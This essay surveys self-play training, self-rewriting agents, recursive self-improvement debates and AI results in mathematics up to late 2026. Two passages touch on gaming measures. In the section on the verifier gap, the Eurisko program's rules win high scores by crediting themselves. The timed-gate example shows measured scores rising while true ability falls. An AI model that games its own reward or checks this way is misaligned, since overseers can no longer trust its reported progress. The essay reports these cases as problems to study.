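Computer programs make convenient problems because running them produces the answer. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model both wrote and solved such problems. The tasks were to predict a program's output, find an input that would give a stated output, or write a program that fitted several examples. Python first ran each proposed program, rejecting any that crashed or gave different results on two runs, and later checked the answers.

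The model also earned a reward for writing tasks, equal to 1 − r, where r was its success rate at solving the task, or zero if r was 0 or 1. Unlike the variance, this reward favoured the hardest tasks that the model could still solve. A task with a 10% success rate earned 0.9, and one with a 50% success rate earned 0.5.

The main experiments started from pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and one example program, which returned its input unchanged. The code-specialised model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every training task was about code. The best model trained on human-written problems still scored higher in mathematics, at 45.8.

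Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps. The other two were still improving, so the experiment does not show where they would have levelled off.

The general-purpose 7B model still made about 80% of its gain when Zhao and colleagues rewarded it only for solving tasks and prompted it to write them, without training it to choose good ones. Leaving earlier tasks out of the prompt reduced the gain more, probably because the model had used them to avoid repeating itself.

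### Questions without a reliable check

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the outside checker with a majority vote. They made two copies of a pretrained model: a challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and a solver, which answers each question ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the answer key. If a share p̂ of the answers agree with it, the challenger's reward is

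1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half of the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers matched the majority.

The average scores on mathematics benchmarks improved quickly and then fell:

| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
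| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The largest of these models made 84% of its total gain in the first round and lost about 40% of that total in the fourth.

Part of the trouble was that the majority answers used as the answer key became less accurate. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, 79% were right in the first round but only 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, and the reward favours questions on which the solver's answers vary, where a majority vote is least reliable. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Huang called the work a proof of concept and acknowledged that the decline in accuracy is a fundamental problem for this approach.

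Wrong answer keys only partly explain the decline. In a separate analysis, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse. The decline showed up on benchmarks with known answers, but the solver's agreement with its own answers would not have revealed it. A developer using this method therefore needs an outside test to know when to stop.

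R-Zero's questions could still replace a modest set of human problems. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.6 to 53.6 with R-Zero and to 53.2 with human-labelled problems. Using R-Zero first and then the human problems raised it to 56.8, so each contributed something the other did not.

### Conjectures that Lean can check

In formal mathematics, a system can write its own problems and still have a strict verifier. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a language model as both a conjecturer, which writes new statements, and a prover, which tries to prove them. The conjecturer trains on those of its statements that the prover could barely prove, so its statements become harder over time. The prover learns by expert iteration. It also keeps working on the original human-derived problems, as *Bourbaki* (2025) points out, so the conjectures only supplement those problems.

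STP started from a model that could already write Lean proofs. It then proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result from expert iteration alone. Expert iteration had stalled because it produced too few correct proofs to learn from, and STP's new conjectures gave the prover more problems it could solve.

STP's progress also slowed. An earlier version of *STP* (2025) reported 26.3% after generating 19.8 billion tokens, and the later result of 28.5% came after 51.3 billion. If the two results are comparable, the last 31.5 billion tokens added only 2.2 percentage points. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics even when STP was prompted with varied statements.

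Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, investigated when such a system could keep growing. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover would have nearly the same success rate on both. In the simplest version, the conjecturer moves at random from familiar theorems to their neighbours. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that the network is well connected. This means that, for some constant κ, every finite set of theorems A satisfies

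κ × (links leading out of A) ≥ sum of the number of links at each theorem in A.

A network that keeps branching can satisfy this condition because a fixed share of the links always leads to new theorems. In a square grid, a block of n by n points has 4n links leading out, but the sum on the right is 4n², so the share leading somewhere new is only 1/n and the condition fails as the block grows. The proof assumes that the network of theorems in mathematics is well connected, but does not establish it.

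Even if the number of theorems grew exponentially, most could be uninteresting, such as ever longer arithmetic problems. STP filtered out artificially complicated conjectures. Chen and Li propose choosing conjectures so that learning from them brings as many other theorems as possible within a few steps of something the prover can already prove.

### Choosing better questions

Several successors to R-Zero try to improve how the challenger chooses its questions. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several solvers and gives an extra reward for questions on which their majority answers differ. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward but directs the challenger towards the solver's weaknesses. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third model, a judge, which evolves alongside the challenger and solver.

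A solver's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to what it can learn. It may give conflicting answers because a question is ambiguous or depends on a fact it can't work out, and practising on such questions will teach it little. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a similar objection for models that use tools to examine images. A question can confuse the solver without requiring a tool or giving it useful practice with one.

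Harder questions can also be difficult to distinguish from flawed ones. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time the challenger supplied a new batch. The drop could mean that the questions were harder, as they should be in a good curriculum, or that more of the answer keys were wrong. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reduces this risk by having the model write questions that it can answer with a search engine, although the answers then depend on documents from outside the model.

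### How much data is "zero data"?

*Absolute Zero*, *R-Zero* and *J-Zero* all have "zero data" in their titles, and *Agent0* (2025) describes its method as free of external data. All four start from pretrained language models, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, so "zero data" accurately describes only the later stage, in which the models write their own problems. That stage could still produce scale-free gains.

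The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Absolute Zero added 3.2 points to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10.2 for a code-specialised Qwen model of similar size. R-Zero added 2.7 points to OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, and 6.5 to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from developing abilities that the models began to acquire in pretraining.

People also supplied the checkers and chose the subject, but only had to do this once. Absolute Zero used Python as its checker, and R-Zero's instructions specified competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

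An older system called Minimo, which Chen and Li discuss, came closer to starting from nothing because its prover learned formal mathematics from scratch, but its conjecturer tended to write longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones. Self-generated text can also reduce the need for human text during pretraining. In *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a model that still needed human text was given a fixed amount of it and, without help from a stronger model, generated more text that improved its own pretraining.

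### The vocabulary gap

Even an endless curriculum might not be enough if all its problems use the same concepts. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that current AI systems are good at searching and recombining within a given set of concepts but rarely introduce new ones. They call this the vocabulary gap. Introducing negative numbers, for example, gave meaning to calculations that had been impossible. A conjecturer that uses only the definitions in Mathlib could write endless statements without introducing a new concept of this kind.

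Cao and Yang define a useful new concept in terms of the search it saves. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a fixed search budget, with L(f) infinite if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the corresponding length after the system adds a concept whose definition has length d. The concept is useful for a family of tasks if

d + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f),

and if some tasks that were out of reach become solvable.

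A reusable lemma illustrates both conditions. Suppose 100 proofs repeat the same 50-line argument. Stating it once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time reduces 5,000 lines to 150. If the system can't find proofs longer than 80 lines, the lemma can also bring a proof that needs the argument twice under that limit. The definition has a technical flaw, since one unsolvable task makes the right-hand side infinite, whatever the savings on other tasks. The sums should presumably include only tasks that were already solvable. Cao and Yang acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual and needs more precise definitions.

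One reply is that the gap depends partly on compute, because a larger search budget lets a system solve more tasks without any new concept. In a formal language, a definition is usually an abbreviation, so a system could in principle do without it. But good definitions can save more work than any realistic increase in compute could handle. If each of 30 successive definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last one in full takes 2³⁰ (about a billion) copies of the original term.

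Another reply is that programs can already invent concepts on a small scale. DreamCoder solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of its solutions into library functions, and uses the larger library to solve further tasks. A theorem prover could do something similar by keeping the definitions and lemmas that shorten its later proofs. Cao and Yang discuss DreamCoder themselves and answer that it works only in a narrow field, with a fixed range of tasks and an evaluator that people supplied.

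Training can also create unnamed concepts inside a network. AlphaGo Zero learned to recognise patterns that no one had given it, and it surpassed players who had learned from centuries of human ideas about Go. But those patterns apply to a single game with fixed rules, so they do not show that a system could invent a concept that reorganises a whole field.

Deciding which concepts to keep may be harder than inventing them. Lean can check whether a definition is well formed and whether proofs using it are valid, but not whether the definition is worth keeping. Its value may become clear only through later problems that nobody could have stated without it. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap. Eurisko, an early discovery program, revised its own rules for judging what was worth pursuing, and some of the resulting rules earned high scores by assigning credit to themselves. Rewarding definitions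 that shorten existing proofs would be harder to exploit, but it would favour convenient abbreviations over concepts that lead to new areas of mathematics.

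## How the gains shrink or grow as the cycle repeats

Harder problems and new concepts keep the cycle going, but how far it gets depends on how much each round adds. Suppose the first round raises a model's score by G points, and each later round adds q times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total gain is

G + qG + q²G + … + qⁿ⁻¹G = G(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q),

or simply nG if q is exactly 1. When q is below 1, the total never passes G/(1 − q), however many rounds the developer pays for. When q is above 1, the gains compound. With a first gain of 10 points:

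| q | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | none |

In practice, q can change from round to round. If performance follows P = a + b log₁₀ C and every round uses the same compute, the round after the nth adds b log₁₀((n + 1)/n). Each gain is smaller than the last, but q rises towards 1 and the total gain grows without limit. But each further gain of b takes nine times as many rounds as have already been run.

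Small experiments on self-training mostly showed a q far below 1. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in its first round and 0.3 in its second, and its score fell in the fourth. AlphaProof, which had a perfect verifier and 80 million problems, kept improving for much longer.

### How rising compute hides diminishing returns

Suppose q is 0.7 when every round uses the same compute, and doubling a round's compute multiplies its gain by 1.4. If a developer doubles the compute every round, each gain is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 times the last, which looks like steady progress. By the tenth round, the developer is using 512 times as much compute as in the first. If the doubling stops, the gains immediately start shrinking by 30% a round.

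A test for compounding therefore has to measure the work behind each gain. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test in which a system improves recursively if the successor it helps build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or improves more with the same work, and if this continues from one generation to the next. Reaching a fixed score with less work isn't enough, because the next improvement may still be harder.

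Progress can fail this test and still speed up. If an improvement needs h hours of human work and m operations of machine work, and people and machines work at rates r and s, it takes at least

max(h/r, m/s).

Suppose one improvement needs 12 months of human work and three months of computing, which can run side by side. The next needs only four months of human work, because AI agents take over much of it, but six months of computing. The wait falls from 12 months to six even though the computing has doubled. Once computing limits the pace, handing more human work to machines no longer shortens the wait. Sunehag thinks something like this may be happening in AI development, where stronger models help write code and prepare training tasks while comparable improvements need more and more total work.

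### Returns to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's charts allow a rough comparison between training a model for longer and letting it think for longer. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it plotted accuracy on AIME problems against reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. It left the numbers off the compute axes, but each appears to span a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later chart that also covered the training of o1's successor, o3, showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

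Away from the extremes, these curves are close to

accuracy (%) ≈ constant + 15 log₁₀ R + 30 log₁₀ I,

where R is the compute for reinforcement learning and I is inference compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning is then worth about as much as √10, or roughly three, times as much inference. A direct comparison of the two models agrees with this. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it.

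Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so both curves must eventually flatten. On a test like AIME, the flattening reflects the test's ceiling as much as the method's limits, so only harder problems would show whether the model is still improving.

The cost of each tenfold increase has changed far more than its benefit. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny addition to pretraining:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase over the previous row |
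|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The early gains from reinforcement learning took very little compute, so they are a poor guide to later ones. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Models have kept improving quickly since then, but developers also improved pretraining, algorithms and the use of inference compute, so this progress doesn't show that the gains from reinforcement learning accelerated.

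#### Hilton's correction

Each tenfold increase in compute seems to help more in pretraining than in inference or reinforcement learning. Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute helps about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Combined with OpenAI's charts, these estimates imply that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to match. One proposed explanation was that reinforcement learning provides very little information. A model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, so it gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as it does in pretraining.

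Hilton pointed out that a constant handicap can't explain a shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute, performance would depend on

log₁₀(C/10,000) = log₁₀ C − 4,

which moves the curve to the right without flattening it. The slope falls only if each unit of compute yields less and less information as training goes on.

Hilton saw several ways this could happen. A pass or fail carries one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time. Harder problems also need longer attempts, and each attempt still ends in a single pass or fail. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many attempts, which alone would halve the slope. A model can also overfit, getting better at its training problems in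 ways that don't help on the test.

Developers can address some of these issues by choosing training problems of suitable difficulty, limiting the length of attempts and collecting more varied problems. Hilton expected them to spend more on problems as compute became the larger expense, and guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, instead of a million times as much. The reasoning behind this guess is sound, and it implies that the returns to compute depend partly on the supply of good problems. Buying those problems from people would help a developer, but the resulting gain would not be scale-free.

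### Systems that improve their own tools

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model but not the training procedure. Compounding is more plausible if the system can also improve the procedure. Several recent experiments let agents rewrite their own instructions, tools and code while the underlying language model stays fixed. The most useful of these experiments include a control in which the agent making the improvements never changes.

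#### Hyperagents

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own part. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and usually builds on the better ones.

They ran it for 100 iterations on two tasks. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which rewards jumping. These are the median test scores from five runs:

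| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent held fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive of earlier versions | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Letting the meta agent change clearly helped. The scores of zero make the gain look larger than it was, because the starting agent failed at paper review by giving its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning the right format. An older system, whose improvement procedure people had adapted to each task, scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the full system's lead over it was not statistically significant.

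The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to build a better grader. The original meta agent made no progress, while the evolved ones raised the score from 0.0 to 0.630. Moving only the meta agent worked almost as well, so the skill at making improvements carried over, including habits such as keeping notes and recording which changes had helped.

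This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving itself, but the advantage didn't grow. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, the systems that began with evolved agents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

#### SelfSearch

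In *Hyperagents*, scores on training or validation tasks helped to decide which versions to build on. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, removed that guidance. An agent reads records of earlier attempts to modify its code, looks for difficulties in them and edits itself. The edited agent carries out the next round. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the final agents on 120 real software bugs. Each figure is the average for two agents that had developed in parallel:

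| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek-V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Edited agent makes the next edit | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Letting the improver evolve added 1.7 and 2.9 percentage points, or 2 and 3.5 bugs out of 120. Each figure comes from a single search, so repeating the experiment could change the result.

The DeepSeek search cost $4.03. One of its agents, running with longer time limits, solved 82.0% of a set of command-line tasks and tied with the best of nine publicly compared agent programs. Cheap improvements like this are valuable even if they don't compound.

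The GPT agents first added generally useful tools for viewing files and replacing text. By the last few rounds, they were mostly refining a program for reading the records of their own edits, which they never used on the test tasks. An agent that judges its tools by how well they help it edit itself can end up improving only at editing itself.

#### CompoundingKernel

Amazon's CompoundingKernel, the system that writes GPU programs, made a much larger improvement to its own machinery. Early in the run, the GPUs were only about 13% busy because agents reserved them while code was still compiling. After a restart that moved compilation elsewhere and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same hardware. AI agents made repairs like these during the run, and people approved them.

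The gains still shrank during the run, with 73% to 85% of the improvement for each group of problems coming in the first 15% of the running time, Qu and colleagues report. No control run shows how the search would have gone without the restart, but a developer can put idle hardware to work only once. A q above 1 would require a long series of such improvements, each at least as valuable as the last.

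### What no automatic check can guarantee

A system that rewrites itself needs a way to decide which changes to keep. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can do this perfectly for every possible program.

In this model, an agent is a program p whose true score J(p) is 1 if the program eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. According to the theorem, no gate is both sound and complete.

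The proof constructs a replacement that defeats any given gate. Start with a program that scores 0. The replacement runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what would justify the verdict:

- If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better.
- If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Variants of the argument also rule out a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and a gate that uses random numbers and may be wrong up to a third of the time. The researchers also proved their main theorems in Lean.

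#### Why useful improvement remains possible

The theorem rules out a perfect gate, but a developer can still make progress with an imperfect one. If 70% of accepted changes add a point and 30% lose a point, ten accepted changes add four points on average. A gate could also accept only changes that come with a formal proof of improvement. Every change it accepted would be a real improvement, but it would miss infinitely many others.

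The theorem also doesn't apply if the gate considers a finite list of proposals and gives each one a fixed time to finish. The gate can then test them all, and it will find an improvement, as measured within the time limit, whenever the list contains one. The trick replacement no longer works because running the gate inside itself would take longer than the limit allows.

The cost is that the measured score can rise while the true score falls. In an example based on the paper's construction, a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to earn any credit within the time limit. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

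| Updates | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A sound and complete gate for the timed score would accept all five updates. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. This example is more worrying for long-running cycles than the theorem because it doesn't require a program designed to trick the gate.

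Formal mathematics avoids the problem for individual proofs, because a proof is finite and Lean can check all of it. But deciding whether a new prover is better than the old one still requires testing it on a sample of theorems.

### Whether AI research as a whole compounds

Experiments on agents' tools keep the language model fixed, but a developer can also use today's models to help build better ones. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, but each doubling needs d times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes d/2 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if d is 1.6, because each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, and slows if d is 2.5, because each takes 25% longer. Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, is about whether d is below 2 and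 how much of the research AI can do.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production. It judges that, after full automation, progress from software alone would more likely than not accelerate. If it didn't, the chip loops could still accelerate progress, though more slowly.

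Taken literally, the formula allows infinite progress in a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this requires the time per cycle to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training and testing a model take time, and a minimum time per cycle would rule out infinite progress in a finite time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, with each cycle bringing a larger improvement than the last.

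Research on scale dependence has found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. If many improvements work like this, part of what looks like progress in algorithms depends on growing compute. The software loop would then progress more slowly on a fixed stock of chips than the historical record suggests.

#### The case for diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a q of 1, this estimate puts q at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a first gain of 10 points would lead to only 2.5 more through feedback. Progress would still continue, because people and additional compute would keep supplying new first gains. Naam expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other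 technology.

Naam argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Sunehag cites independent support for the claim about ideas from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across many industries and products. AI might be different because, unlike a better drug or crop, it can do research. Naam already accounts for this feedback and estimates that it is weak, but its exact size depends on a model and on data that Naam considers inadequate. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

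Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, expects friction to be the main obstacle. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that models will become central to developing their successors, but argues that adding compute and agents also adds waste and repetition. Lambert draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that intelligence becomes harder to understand as science learns more about it.

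Sunehag cites some direct evidence of this friction, an estimate based on OpenAI's published curves for a security benchmark. By this estimate, four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and 16 agents used about twice as many again. Agent teams do save time, since four agents that use twice the tokens could finish in half the time if they divide the work evenly. But doubling the speed by quadrupling the number of agents is a weak basis for a runaway process. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that very large teams will bring dramatic gains.

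#### Replies to the sceptics

Better models can also reduce friction, which is the best reply to the argument from friction. The evolved agents in *Hyperagents* kept notes to avoid repeating mistakes, and CompoundingKernel removed a bottleneck that had wasted most of its hardware. Current losses therefore don't set a permanent limit on q, but because of them, anyone who forecasts acceleration has to explain why friction will fall faster than the remaining problems get harder.

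Another objection is that people who use AI at work see nothing like a runaway process. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. What people see at work is compatible with his forecast if AI research is easier to automate than most jobs. Much of that research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which suits the generate-and-check cycle unusually well.

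In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) doubts that the debate should be so central. Introducing Naam's article, he argued that AI was already improving so quickly that it would soon be far beyond people at most tasks, with or without an explosion. In the simple model, too, a low q need not mean a small total. A first gain of 100 points with a q of 0.5 adds up to 200 points, and a first gain of 10 points with a q of 1.1 takes 12 rounds to exceed that total.

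### Why mathematical results may come in a rush

Mathematics could advance very rapidly and then slow down for a long time. In *The future of human mathematics* (2026), Hilton imagines AI systems that are vastly better than people at every mathematical task. These systems still could not solve everything at once, just as they could not immediately work out perfect play in chess, because there are too many possibilities to search. Hilton suspects that a small percentage increase in compute adds at best a small chance of solving any given problem. If so, the rate of new results depends on the percentage growth rate of compute.

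That growth must eventually slow. In the very long run, a civilisation that expands through space can increase its resources at most in proportion to the cube of time, because it can spread no faster than light in three dimensions. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute solves another 100 problems from a fixed list. While compute grows tenfold a year, mathematicians get 100 solutions a year. If compute instead grows as t³, the number of solutions per year is about

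130/t,

or 13 in the tenth year and about one in the hundredth. Hilton pictures an initial flurry of excitement, followed after a few generations by a time when the proof of an old conjecture is a rare event.

The list of problems can grow, since people and AI systems can always pose new ones. Hilton answers that the most interesting questions will tend to be taken up first, and that the trillionth most interesting theorem will probably involve so many arbitrary choices that it resembles a puzzle. His claim is less certain than the limit on compute, because new ideas can open new subjects. Negative numbers did this, and nobody could have ranked the questions in those subjects beforehand.

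Hilton is not confident in the argument, which leaves the timing of the slowdown open. Rapid progress could last for decades before then and include a period in which gains compound. Hilton expects AI to surpass people at purely formal problems such as theorem proving before 2030, and sees little sign that growth in algorithms, compute and data will stall before that.

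## What AI systems have proved in mathematics, and what it took

Part of the rush Hilton imagined has already happened. In July 2025, the best AI systems could solve most problems in a competition for school students. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis, shown that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and worked out how fast any method can multiply very large matrices. How strongly these results support the idea of scale-free gains depends on how much they relied on people and how many attempts failed.

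### From olympiads to open problems

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind then built a research agent, Aletheia, on top of Deep Think. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain that one part of Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, another checks it for flaws and a third revises it, until the checker approves the proof or the attempts run out. The separate checker helped because the model could spot errors in a finished proof that it had missed while writing it.

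On olympiad-style problems, Deep Think's accuracy rose substantially as inference compute grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. By January 2026, a new version needed only about a hundredth as much compute for the same results. Accuracy was much lower on PhD-level exercises, and Feng and colleagues concluded that more inference compute would not be enough for research. Aletheia did better, partly because it could report failure instead of giving an answer. It answered fewer than 60% of the exercises, but more than 82% of its answers were right.

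Open problems were harder still. Aletheia tried 700 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved four on its own. Its developers rated the novelty of three solutions as negligible and the fourth as minor. Another apparent success was on a problem from 1980 that turned out to be nearly identical to a 2012 exam question for China's olympiad team. Some problems stay open for decades because few people try them, so a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty.

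In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a much more prominent Erdős problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ above zero. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes OpenAI as saying that AI had never before solved a prominent open problem, central to a subfield, autonomously. Larger results followed within months:

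| Month in 2026 | Result | Whose AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | OpenAI |
| July | Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory | OpenAI |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic |
| August | Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science | OpenAI |
| September | Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force | OpenAI |
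| October | Results on 372 open problems | OpenAI |
| November | Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations without a force | Several models, working with two mathematicians |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| November | Proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | OpenAI |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic, working with a mathematician |

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2-by-2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs make determinants of large tables fairly quick to compute. The new proofs, both of which have Lean versions, establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for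 the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Experts disagree about what it means for P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson, who described the two releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), wrote later that week that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far", but Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

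### Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's agents proved that it need not. Under a smooth force, a fluid at rest can form a shrinking vortex whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

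To make a fluid blow up on paper, one can pick any velocity that becomes infinite and define the force f as whatever balances the equation. Normally, f becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a motion whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that f is smooth.

#### The human method

Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, mathematicians in Madrid, had developed most of the strategy before OpenAI began working on the problem. The strategy starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple. As Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon, the existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then another ripple can be added to it in the same way. Infinitely many such steps can fit into a finite time. For example, if the nth step takes 2^(−n) seconds and doubles the top speed, the speed becomes infinite after one second.

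By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this approach to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the remaining difficulty was making the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also said that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to theirs and Fan Zheng's.

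#### The search

OpenAI launched its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.

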